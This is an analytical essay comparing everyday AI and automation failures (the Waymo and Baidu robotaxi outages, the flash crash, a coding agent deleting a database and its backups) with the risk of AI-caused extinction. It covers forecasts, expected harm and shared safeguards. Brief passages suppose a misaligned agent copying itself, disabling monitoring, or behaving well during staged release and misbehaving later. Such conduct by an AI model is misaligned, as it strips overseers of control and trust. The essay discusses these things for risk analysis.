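Waymo has about 70 remote assistants. Suppose all of them are working and each request takes a minute, so they can answer 70 requests a minute. They can keep up with 60 requests a minute, but if 100 arrive each minute, the queue grows by 30 a minute. After 20 minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait almost nine minutes. A system can cope well with small blackouts and still fail suddenly in a large one.

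The stalled cars also held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. People had to retrieve cars manually in at least 63 cases. Bryant Walker Smith noted in a post for Stanford CIS that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might need to move the cars in a particular order. Remote assistance that treats each car separately may not be able to do this.

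Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the problems began, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake. Stopping and asking for help is usually a safe response to uncertainty for one car, but it becomes dangerous when hundreds of cars do it on streets that ambulances need.

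Waymo can now notify its whole fleet of a regional blackout, so the cars don't need to request help at each dark traffic light, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This should shorten the queue of requests, but if Waymo sends the notice when it shouldn't, every car that receives it may make the same mistake (a common-mode failure).

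A similar failure happened in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026, when about 100 robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the road. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). A Chinese commentary, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes the stoppage to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud computers, though this is not an official finding. The commentary also says that other vehicles ran into the back of some of the robotaxis and that one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours.

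China stopped issuing new robotaxi permits after the incident, according to unnamed sources cited by The Straits Times in *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that permits were available again by late July. A draft national standard would require a car to handle a lost connection by itself, which would remove the shared dependence on the cloud.

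### Normal accidents and the flash crash

Some large accidents happen without a serious fault in any one component. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that such accidents are inevitable in systems with both complex interactions and tight coupling. Interactions are complex when components affect each other in ways that operators cannot foresee or quickly understand. Tight coupling means that one event leads rapidly to the next, with little chance to pause or substitute something else.

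Perrow thought these properties required incompatible kinds of management. Complex interactions require decentralised decisions, because people close to the problem understand it best, while tight coupling requires central control, because everyone must respond quickly and consistently. Additional safeguards may not help, since they also add complexity. Williams and Yampolskiy cite the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where conflicting readings from two pressure gauges added to the operators' confusion.

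The stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 fits this theory well. According to a joint report by two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, an investment company used an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, in an already nervous market. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, so it would normally sell more slowly when there was less trading.

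But high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, began passing the contracts among themselves. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. Trading volume rose although few new buyers had arrived, and the program responded by selling faster. Share prices fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, and some shares traded for a cent.

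An automatic rule at the futures exchange then stopped trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and prices soon recovered. The pause loosened the coupling by breaking the chain of sales without anyone having to understand its cause.

The causes are still disputed. The exchange's operator objected that the large sale was only a small part of that day's trading. US prosecutors later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. If his orders contributed, the crash also involved misuse. The selling program still failed at its task, because trading volume was a poor measure of how much it could sell without disrupting the market.

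High-reliability theorists reply to Perrow that some organisations, with US Navy aircraft carriers often cited as an example, operate complex, tightly coupled systems for long periods with very few major accidents. The psychologist Karl Weick found that such organisations put safety first, keep spare capacity, train constantly and encourage staff to look for early signs of trouble. They avoid Perrow's dilemma by setting goals and culture centrally while letting people on the spot make decisions.

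Both theories are hard to disprove, because Perrow's supporters can say that an organisation without an accident has yet to have one, and his opponents can say that an organisation that had one was no longer a high-reliability organisation. Williams and Yampolskiy describe an attempt by Shrivastava and colleagues to combine the theories. In the combined theory, a good safety record makes staff complacent, which leads to practical drift away from written procedures. This does little harm until an emergency suddenly requires everyone to act together. The theory implies that a long period without accidents is weak evidence of safety if nobody has checked whether staff still follow the procedures.

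### Can better systems be more dangerous?

The blogger Cook argues in *The valley of medium reliability* that moderately reliable systems can be more dangerous than poor ones. People prepare for failures when a system often fails, but they stop preparing when it becomes moderately reliable, even though it still fails. A system that never fails hardly requires preparation. Cook gives the example of satellite navigation, which became dangerous once it was good enough for people to trust it blindly.

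Suppose a hospital's software fails 100 times a year. Staff keep paper records as a backup, so each failure does one unit of harm, for a total of 100 a year. When the software improves to one failure a year, the hospital gives up its paper records, and that failure does 1,000 units of harm. If the software improves again, to one failure in 100 years, the average falls to 10 units a year. The intermediate version does the most harm, although it is 100 times as reliable as the first.

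Cook offers examples rather than data, and one of them shows how to avoid the problem. Hospitals have backup generators even though power cuts are rare, because they prepare according to how bad a power cut would be, not how often one happens. But backup also depends on people keeping their skills. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, cites a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI fell by about 6% after several months of working with it. It also describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when this took extra effort. These studies support part of Cook's argument, but they do not show that total harm rises as AI becomes more reliable.

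### Which conditions do AI systems meet?

A small failure is most likely to become a large one when the system controls something dangerous, many copies share the same fault, and events move too quickly for people to intervene. The risk is greater still if the harm is hard to reverse and people no longer have another way to do the task. Arnold and Toner also cite competitive pressure, which can lead companies and armed forces to deploy systems before they are ready.

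The evidence for shared faults is strongest for robotaxis. The San Francisco and Wuhan outages happened in real traffic, and Waymo's recalls covered thousands of cars with the same software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that language-model agents built on the same underlying model may also fail together, but says that evidence of this in deployed systems is limited. A consistent bias is more likely to affect every copy at once than errors that vary from one attempt to the next.

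AI agents can also act too quickly for people to intervene. The PocketOS agent deleted a database and its backups in nine seconds, though this harmed only one company and its customers.

There is much less public evidence that unreliable AI systems have unsupervised control over anything that could kill thousands of people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 67 agents from December 2024, most of which were designed for software engineering or general computer use. The report names finance, energy management and scientific research as areas where agents' failures could matter more, but does not show that agents already control critical equipment there. It finds that AI systems have generally become more reliable and that companies therefore use them more, but concludes that no combination of existing methods makes them reliable enough for critical uses. Operators can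 still limit the damage from an unreliable system by requiring independent evidence before it acts, releasing updates in stages, and keeping a backup that works without it.

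## How does the expected harm compare with that of catastrophic scenarios?

For failures that happen often, expected harm is exposure × failure rate × severity. Suppose hospitals use an alert system on 10 million patients a year. If it delays treatment for one patient in 10,000, and one in ten of those delays is fatal, the expected harm is 10,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.1 = 100 deaths a year. Researchers can check all three numbers by following patients.

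The expected harm of a catastrophe is its probability multiplied by its severity. An event with a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing everyone alive, roughly 8 billion people, has an expected harm of 8,000 deaths a year. Nobody can check that probability by counting past cases, because there are none.

Incompetent systems could also cause catastrophes. For example, a false warning of nuclear attack from an automated system could kill millions. An average based only on ordinary accidents leaves out such events, so they should be counted with the catastrophic scenarios.

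### Gross harm and net harm

Gross harm is all the harm a system causes, and net harm is that amount minus the harm that would have happened without the system. In the IIHS study, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, and human drivers would have had about 203 over the same distance. The gross harm was therefore 64 crashes, and the net harm was about minus 139 crashes.

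The net figure depends on how many miles human drivers would have driven without Waymo. Some of Waymo's 50 million miles were empty trips between passengers, and some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or stayed at home. If human drivers would have driven only 35 million miles, they would have had 142 crashes, and Waymo's net harm would be minus 78 crashes. Net harm would be zero if they would have driven only about 16 million miles.

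Gross harm can be very large even when net harm is negative. Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year, with about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. If software drove all those miles with half that death rate, its crashes would kill about 20,000 people a year, but it would save about 20,000 others. The deaths would be easy to see, but nobody could identify the people saved. Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, said in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive that people should judge self-driving cars by data from millions of miles, not by a single viral video.

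A negative net harm does not excuse a fault that the company could fix. If a cheap software update would have prevented 20 of Waymo's 64 crashes, failing to install it would have caused 20 avoidable crashes, regardless of how many crashes human drivers would have had. Other systems have no such benefit to offset their failures. Most of Robodebt's false debts would not have existed without the scheme, so its net harm was close to its gross harm.

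### The break-even probability

Suppose competence failures kill 1,000 people a year worldwide, after subtracting any lives the systems save. With a world population of 8 billion, a one in 8 million annual chance of extinction has the same expected number of deaths. Over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, this annual chance adds up to about one in 100,000, or 0.001%.

This comparison counts only the people alive when the extinction happens, not later generations. If competence failures killed 10,000 people a year instead, the break-even probability would be ten times higher, at about 0.01% by 2100. The comparison therefore requires judging only whether the probability of catastrophe is above or below the break-even point.

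### What forecasters and surveys estimate

People in the field often call their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe "p(doom)". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds, and that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction while others use it more broadly.

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, estimated the risk of extinction specifically. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how they explained and debated their estimates for four months. Both groups had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither changed the other's views much.

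The table converts the tournament's estimates of extinction caused by AI into deaths by spreading each probability evenly over 78 years and assuming a population of 8 billion.

| Forecasters | Probability by 2100 | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median | 0.38% | 390,000 |
| Superforecasters, 75th percentile | 1% | 1.0 million |
| AI experts, 25th percentile | 0.25% | 260,000 |
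| AI experts, median | 3% | 3.1 million |
| AI experts, 75th percentile | 12% | 12 million |

These figures do not account for other catastrophes that AI might prevent, for instance by speeding up vaccine development. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of extinction from all causes by 2100. Subtracting the 0.38% for AI leaves roughly 0.6% for other causes, although medians from separate questions do not add up exactly. If AI reduced the risk from other causes by a tenth, its net contribution to extinction risk would fall to about 0.32%.

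Surveys of AI researchers have produced higher estimates. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts put three differently worded questions to randomly chosen groups of researchers, and the median answers were 5% or 10%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. But Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* says that the questions covered both extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, which might not kill anyone. A 5% chance of extinction within 100 years would mean 4 million expected deaths a year, but the figure would be lower if part of the 5% were disempowerment.

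The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey that asked about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than 10% of the world's population, and separately about a smaller harmful event. The difference in scale greatly affects expected harm. If an event that kills 50 people has a 70% chance of happening over 24 years, it adds about 1.5 expected deaths a year, while a 1% chance over the same period of a catastrophe that kills 800 million people adds about 330,000.

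In June 2026, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published the judgements of 272 experts on 24 categories of AI risk. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the experts considered 18 of the categories more than 10% likely to become catastrophic within five years. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or severe damage to democracy or privacy. The result cannot be converted into expected deaths, because a 10% chance of a million deaths in five years is 20,000 expected deaths a year, while the same chance of a purely financial loss is none.

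### Setting the estimates beside known deaths

Documented deaths from automation are far fewer than any figure in the table. The two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, NHTSA counted 14 deaths in its review of Autopilot crashes, Patriot batteries killed three allied airmen in 2003, and Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg. That makes 364 deaths in about 20 years, or fewer than 20 a year.

This is a minimum because it covers only well-known cases. Nobody has counted the deaths from less visible failures, such as medical software that misses a disease. But even if the true number were 10,000 a year, the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction would imply about 39 times as many expected deaths.

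Total road deaths are closer to the expected deaths from AI extinction. The World Health Organization puts them at about 1.2 million a year worldwide, nearly all in crashes of vehicles with human drivers. A 1.2% chance of extinction by 2100 would give about the same number of expected deaths per year, and that probability lies between the superforecasters' median and the AI experts'. If automated driving halved road deaths everywhere, it would save about 600,000 people a year, more than the expected yearly deaths from AI extinction at the superforecasters' median. Delaying safe automated driving could therefore also lead to a great many deaths. However, a robotaxi does not need the very general abilities that worry most of these forecasters, so society could in principle have robotaxis without building AI that has those abilities.

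### Are the probabilities good enough to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on such numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they describe three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic.

One way to estimate the probability of a catastrophe is to use past events. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the crashes of similar drivers, but there are no comparable past events for extinction by AI. Another way is to use a well-supported theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how frequency falls with size, so they can estimate how often a very large asteroid would hit the Earth. No such theory predicts whether people will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

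The remaining basis for an estimate is a forecaster's own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that in the XPT, an AI expert at the 75th percentile gave a probability at least 100 times that of a superforecaster at the 25th percentile. They also argue that even the best track record cannot show whether a forecaster overestimates very rare events.

A forecaster who always gives the true probability is hard to distinguish from one who does the same but never goes below 1%. Their forecasts differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, and then by at most one percentage point. If the second forecaster's minimum is ε, and true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap between their scores under the common logarithmic rule is about ε². The scores of individual forecasts vary by about 0.3, so the random error in an average of N forecasts is about 0.3/√N. For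 that error to be smaller than ε², N must be around 1/ε⁴. With ε at 1%, distinguishing the two would take on the order of 100 million forecasts, or about a trillion under another common rule, the Brier score.

The same logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor think this encourages uncertain forecasters to choose numbers at the high end of their range. They also suspect that people who worry about AI are more likely to forecast its risks. The make-up of the XPT gives this some support. About 42% of its experts and 9% of its superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members consider AI a major threat to humanity.

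Forecasters reply that a prediction without a number is still a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is also a prediction about an unprecedented event. A number would show how large an effect they expect. Governments also have to plan for the escalation of a war between nuclear powers, although they have almost no past cases to count. People who disagree can also state in advance how much a particular event, such as an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, would change their estimates.

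This reply shows that numbers make disagreements clearer, but not that any of the numbers is accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI progress and do not object to academic forecasts of extinction. They do object to burdensome public measures that a government can justify only by citing somebody's guess.

So far, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions have been resolved, which allows a limited test of the forecasters' judgement. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both superforecasters and experts underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given 8.6%. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%.

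Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the more accurate participants were no more or less worried about long-term risks than the others. The results therefore don't show that the experts are also closer to the truth about extinction. They mainly weaken the argument that extinction is unlikely because AI will develop slowly.

How the question is asked may affect the estimate even more than who answers it. In a related survey, members of the public estimated the risk of extinction to be about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "one in 10,000", instead of percentages. An employee of the institute said in the discussion of its announcement that the effect was probably smaller for experts, who had already thought about the question, and for superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. Nobody had tested this. If the superforecasters'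 median were a million times too high, the expected harm would be 0.4 deaths a year instead of 390,000, well below even the documented deaths from automation.

The comparison with 1,000 deaths a year would reverse only if the superforecasters' median were about 390 times too high. The estimates vary so much that an error that large is possible, but anyone who relies on it needs a reason to think the true probability is below one in 100,000. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has justified a high number, but that doesn't justify a very low one. One reader of their essay made a similar point, asking why policies should have to be helpful if the risk is negligible but not also if it is high.

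### Tiny probabilities and future people

Comparing expected harms can lead to strange conclusions when the possible loss has no upper limit. In Pascal's wager, a person should believe in God however unlikely God's existence is, because the possible reward is infinite. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same reasoning in the claim that preventing extinction should always come first because extinction would also keep all future people from being born.

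The calculation so far avoids this problem because it limits the loss to 8 billion deaths. With that limit, a catastrophe with a one-in-a-trillion chance of happening each year has an expected harm of less than a hundredth of a death a year, and governments could ignore it. The estimate of a 0.38% probability by 2100 may be wrong, but it is large enough to act on, since people routinely insure their homes against less likely events.

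If future people count, the loss from extinction is no longer limited to the people alive today. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known version of this argument in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). If the Earth can support a billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lives for 100 years, then extinction would prevent 10^16 lives. An annual extinction probability of one in 10 trillion would then have the same expected loss as 1,000 deaths a year. If only living people count, the probability would have to be one in 8 million. The larger figure assumes that failing to create a person is as bad as a death, which many philosophers deny. On that assumption, almost any non-zero estimate of the probability of extinction would make preventing it the priority.

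David Thorstad, another philosopher, objects in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that this reasoning ignores later risks. Humanity may survive this century and still go extinct in the next. Suppose the chance of extinction is r in every century. Humanity then survives (1 − r)/r more centuries on average. Removing all of this century's risk but none of the later risk raises that average to 1/r, a gain of one century.

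| Extinction risk per century | Expected centuries | Expected centuries if this century is safe | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 1% | 99 | 100 | 1 |
| 20% in this century, then 0.01% | 8,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |

With constant risk, the gain is one century whether the risk is high or low. That is a very large benefit, but much less than 10^16 lives. The value is astronomical only if, as in the last row, the present is unusually dangerous and the risk later falls to almost nothing and stays there. Some people who worry about AI expect this, for example because a well-controlled superintelligent system might prevent later disasters. But a prediction about thousands of centuries is much harder to support than a prediction about this one.

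At the probabilities estimated in the XPT, human extinction caused by AI has a larger expected harm than ordinary failures, even if future people count for nothing. The comparison depends on Bostrom's argument about future people only if the probability of extinction is very low.

### What an extra unit of effort prevents

Where to spend the next dollar depends on how much harm it would prevent, not only on which total harm is larger. Suppose competence failures kill 1,000 people a year, and $10 million of additional testing would prevent 2% of those deaths, or 20 a year. The superforecasters' median forecast implies 390,000 expected deaths a year from extinction by AI. Spending the $10 million on that risk instead would prevent as many expected deaths if it reduced the risk by about one part in 20,000.

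Reducing the risk of catastrophe by one part in 20,000 looks like a small improvement, but no one knows how to measure it. A company that tests a change to its braking software can count crashes before and after. A research group that tries to prevent loss of control over future systems may reduce the risk by far more than one part in 20,000, or not at all. It could also increase the risk, for instance by helping companies build more capable systems sooner.

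A second reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made the related point that forecasters who estimate p(doom) do not say what they assume people will do about the risk. For an asteroid, forecasters can estimate the danger if nobody intervenes. For AI, a future without safety work is hard to define, because companies must make their systems controllable in order to sell them. A forecaster may give a low probability because they expect a great deal of successful safety work, so a low estimate does not show that the work is unnecessary.

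The benefit of extra effort also depends on what others are already doing. A robotaxi company loses money and permits when its cars crash, so it has a strong reason to fix faults without public help. The incentive is weaker when the victims, such as welfare recipients or patients, never learn about the error. Companies also have a weak incentive to prevent extinction, since each would bear only a tiny part of the loss. Extra public effort may therefore achieve more against unnoticed failures and catastrophes than against robotaxi crashes.

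### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harm?

A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Critics of effective altruism likewise argue that a preoccupation with speculative futures draws research and regulation away from discrimination, loss of privacy and threats to workers.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyzes the charge that discussing existential risk distracts from present harm. For the charge to hold, the discussion would have to cause certain effects, such as more hype and investment, and those effects would have to draw attention away from present harm. The paper doubts that the discussion causes the investment, because the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the worry. It accepts that technology executives who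 oppose regulation and propose to regulate themselves could distract from current harms. It also accepts that very abstract talk about systems that do not yet exist could do so, if the speakers also play down the harm from existing systems.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of AI's existential risks affects ordinary readers. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group, which read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how large their impact would be.

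Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 points in the third. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, ratings for those harms should have fallen.

| Rating of immediate harms | Change after existential-risk headlines | Clear after correction for multiple tests? |
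|---|---|---|
| Capability, study 1 (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Yes |
| Capability, study 3 (1 to 5) | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood, study 2 (1 to 10) | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood, study 3 (1 to 10) | +0.07 | No |
| Impact, study 2 (1 to 10) | −0.42 | Borderline (p = 0.051) |
| Impact, study 3 (1 to 10) | +0.11 | No |

Only the impact rating in the second study fell, and the result did not recur in the larger third study. The correction for multiple tests matters because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many will produce a few striking results by chance. Participants in every group also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

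These ratings address only part of the charge. Although people can become more worried about one danger without worrying less about another, a research agency with a fixed budget has to take money from one to give more to the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore concludes that the experiments weigh against distraction in individuals but leave open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

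To answer this, researchers would need a different kind of study, such as one that tracks grants, staff and new rules over several years to measure whether work on present harms shrank as work on catastrophic risk grew. They would have to account for the possibility that concern about catastrophe increased the total budget. The experiments also tested only one set of headlines, whereas legislators may hear the same argument for years from people with a financial interest in it.

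### Harms that accumulate

Both sides of this dispute usually treat present harm and existential risk as separate. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that the first can lead to the second. She contrasts a decisive catastrophe, in which a very powerful system suddenly destroys humanity or its prospects, with an accumulative one. In the accumulative case, many smaller disruptions weaken institutions, markets and trust until a further shock causes a collapse from which society cannot recover.

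She illustrates this with an imagined world in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has spread, automation has eliminated many jobs, and household devices are easy to hack. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people no longer trust official information, and small errors in automated systems become serious because conditions have changed so much. Governments cannot coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

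Competence failures are only part of this scenario. The cyberattack and much of the disinformation are misuse, and the job losses come from systems that work well. The errors matter because they happen together, when people have little capacity to deal with them. This resembles the common-mode failures of robotaxis, but across a whole society.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, citing COVID-19, which spread from one region to disrupt economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread around the world, but the world recovered from it, so it does not show that a collapse would be permanent.

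Whether harms accumulate depends on how fast people repair them. Suppose AI failures add 5 units of damage to a society's institutions each year, and people repair half of the existing damage each year. The damage levels off at 10 units (5/0.5). If they repair only a tenth each year, it rises towards 50 units (5/0.1). A society that collapses at 40 units would survive at the first repair rate but collapse after 16 years at the second, although the yearly harm is the same.

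Repairs have often worked. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX, and Boeing corrected MCAS before the plane carried passengers again. Kasirzadeh's argument depends on damage to trust and institutions also making such repairs harder. This is plausible, since a public that distrusts its regulators may not follow their warnings, but her scenario is a thought experiment, not evidence that this is happening. She says researchers still need methods to measure how these risks combine, and suggests computer simulations.

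If she is right, the expected harm of ordinary failures should include any change they make to the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose a year of competence failures kills 1,000 people and also raises the chance of a collapse that kills all 8 billion people by one in 8 million. The expected harm of those failures is then 2,000 deaths instead of 1,000. No one can currently estimate the added chance, and it could be negative for a system that reduces harm overall, such as a robotaxi that keeps people out of hospital.

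### Safeguards that serve both

A government can act before these disputes are settled. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are helpful on balance even if the existential risk is negligible. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field should not draw a sharp line between catastrophic and other risks. Several safeguards against competence failures could also reduce the chance or size of a catastrophe.

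| Safeguard | Ordinary failure | Catastrophic scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on what a system may change | A coding agent misreads a command and tries to delete a database | A misaligned agent tries to copy itself or disable monitoring |
| Independent evidence before an irreversible action | A face match leads to the arrest of an innocent person | A false warning leads to a missile launch |
| Release in stages | A faulty update crashes computers | A dangerous behaviour appears only after deployment |
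| Backups that work without the system | A hospital loses its software for a day | An attack or shared fault disables many services at once |
| Mandatory incident reports with figures on use | A regulator finds a robotaxi's repeated error | Regulators notice several kinds of damage growing together |

Kasirzadeh proposes an oversight system based on the same logic. Separate bodies would monitor particular sectors and share their findings, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system, while a central authority would oversee the most advanced AI development. The sector bodies would be useful even without a threat of catastrophe, but the case for the central authority depends more on how likely a decisive catastrophe is.

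The safeguards in the table are weaker against a capable system that tries to evade them. A limit on permissions reliably stops an agent that has made a mistake, because it isn't looking for a way around the limit. A misaligned system might find one. It might also behave well during a staged release and misbehave later, whereas a faulty file crashes the first computers that receive it.

Some measures help with only one of the two problems. Better detection of pedestrians at night saves lives on the road but does nothing to prevent a loss of control over advanced AI. A ban on training more capable models might reduce that risk, but it would also delay systems that make fewer mistakes, and it would be a serious error if the risk were negligible. Estimates of catastrophic risk matter most for decisions like this, where no less drastic measure would have the same effect.
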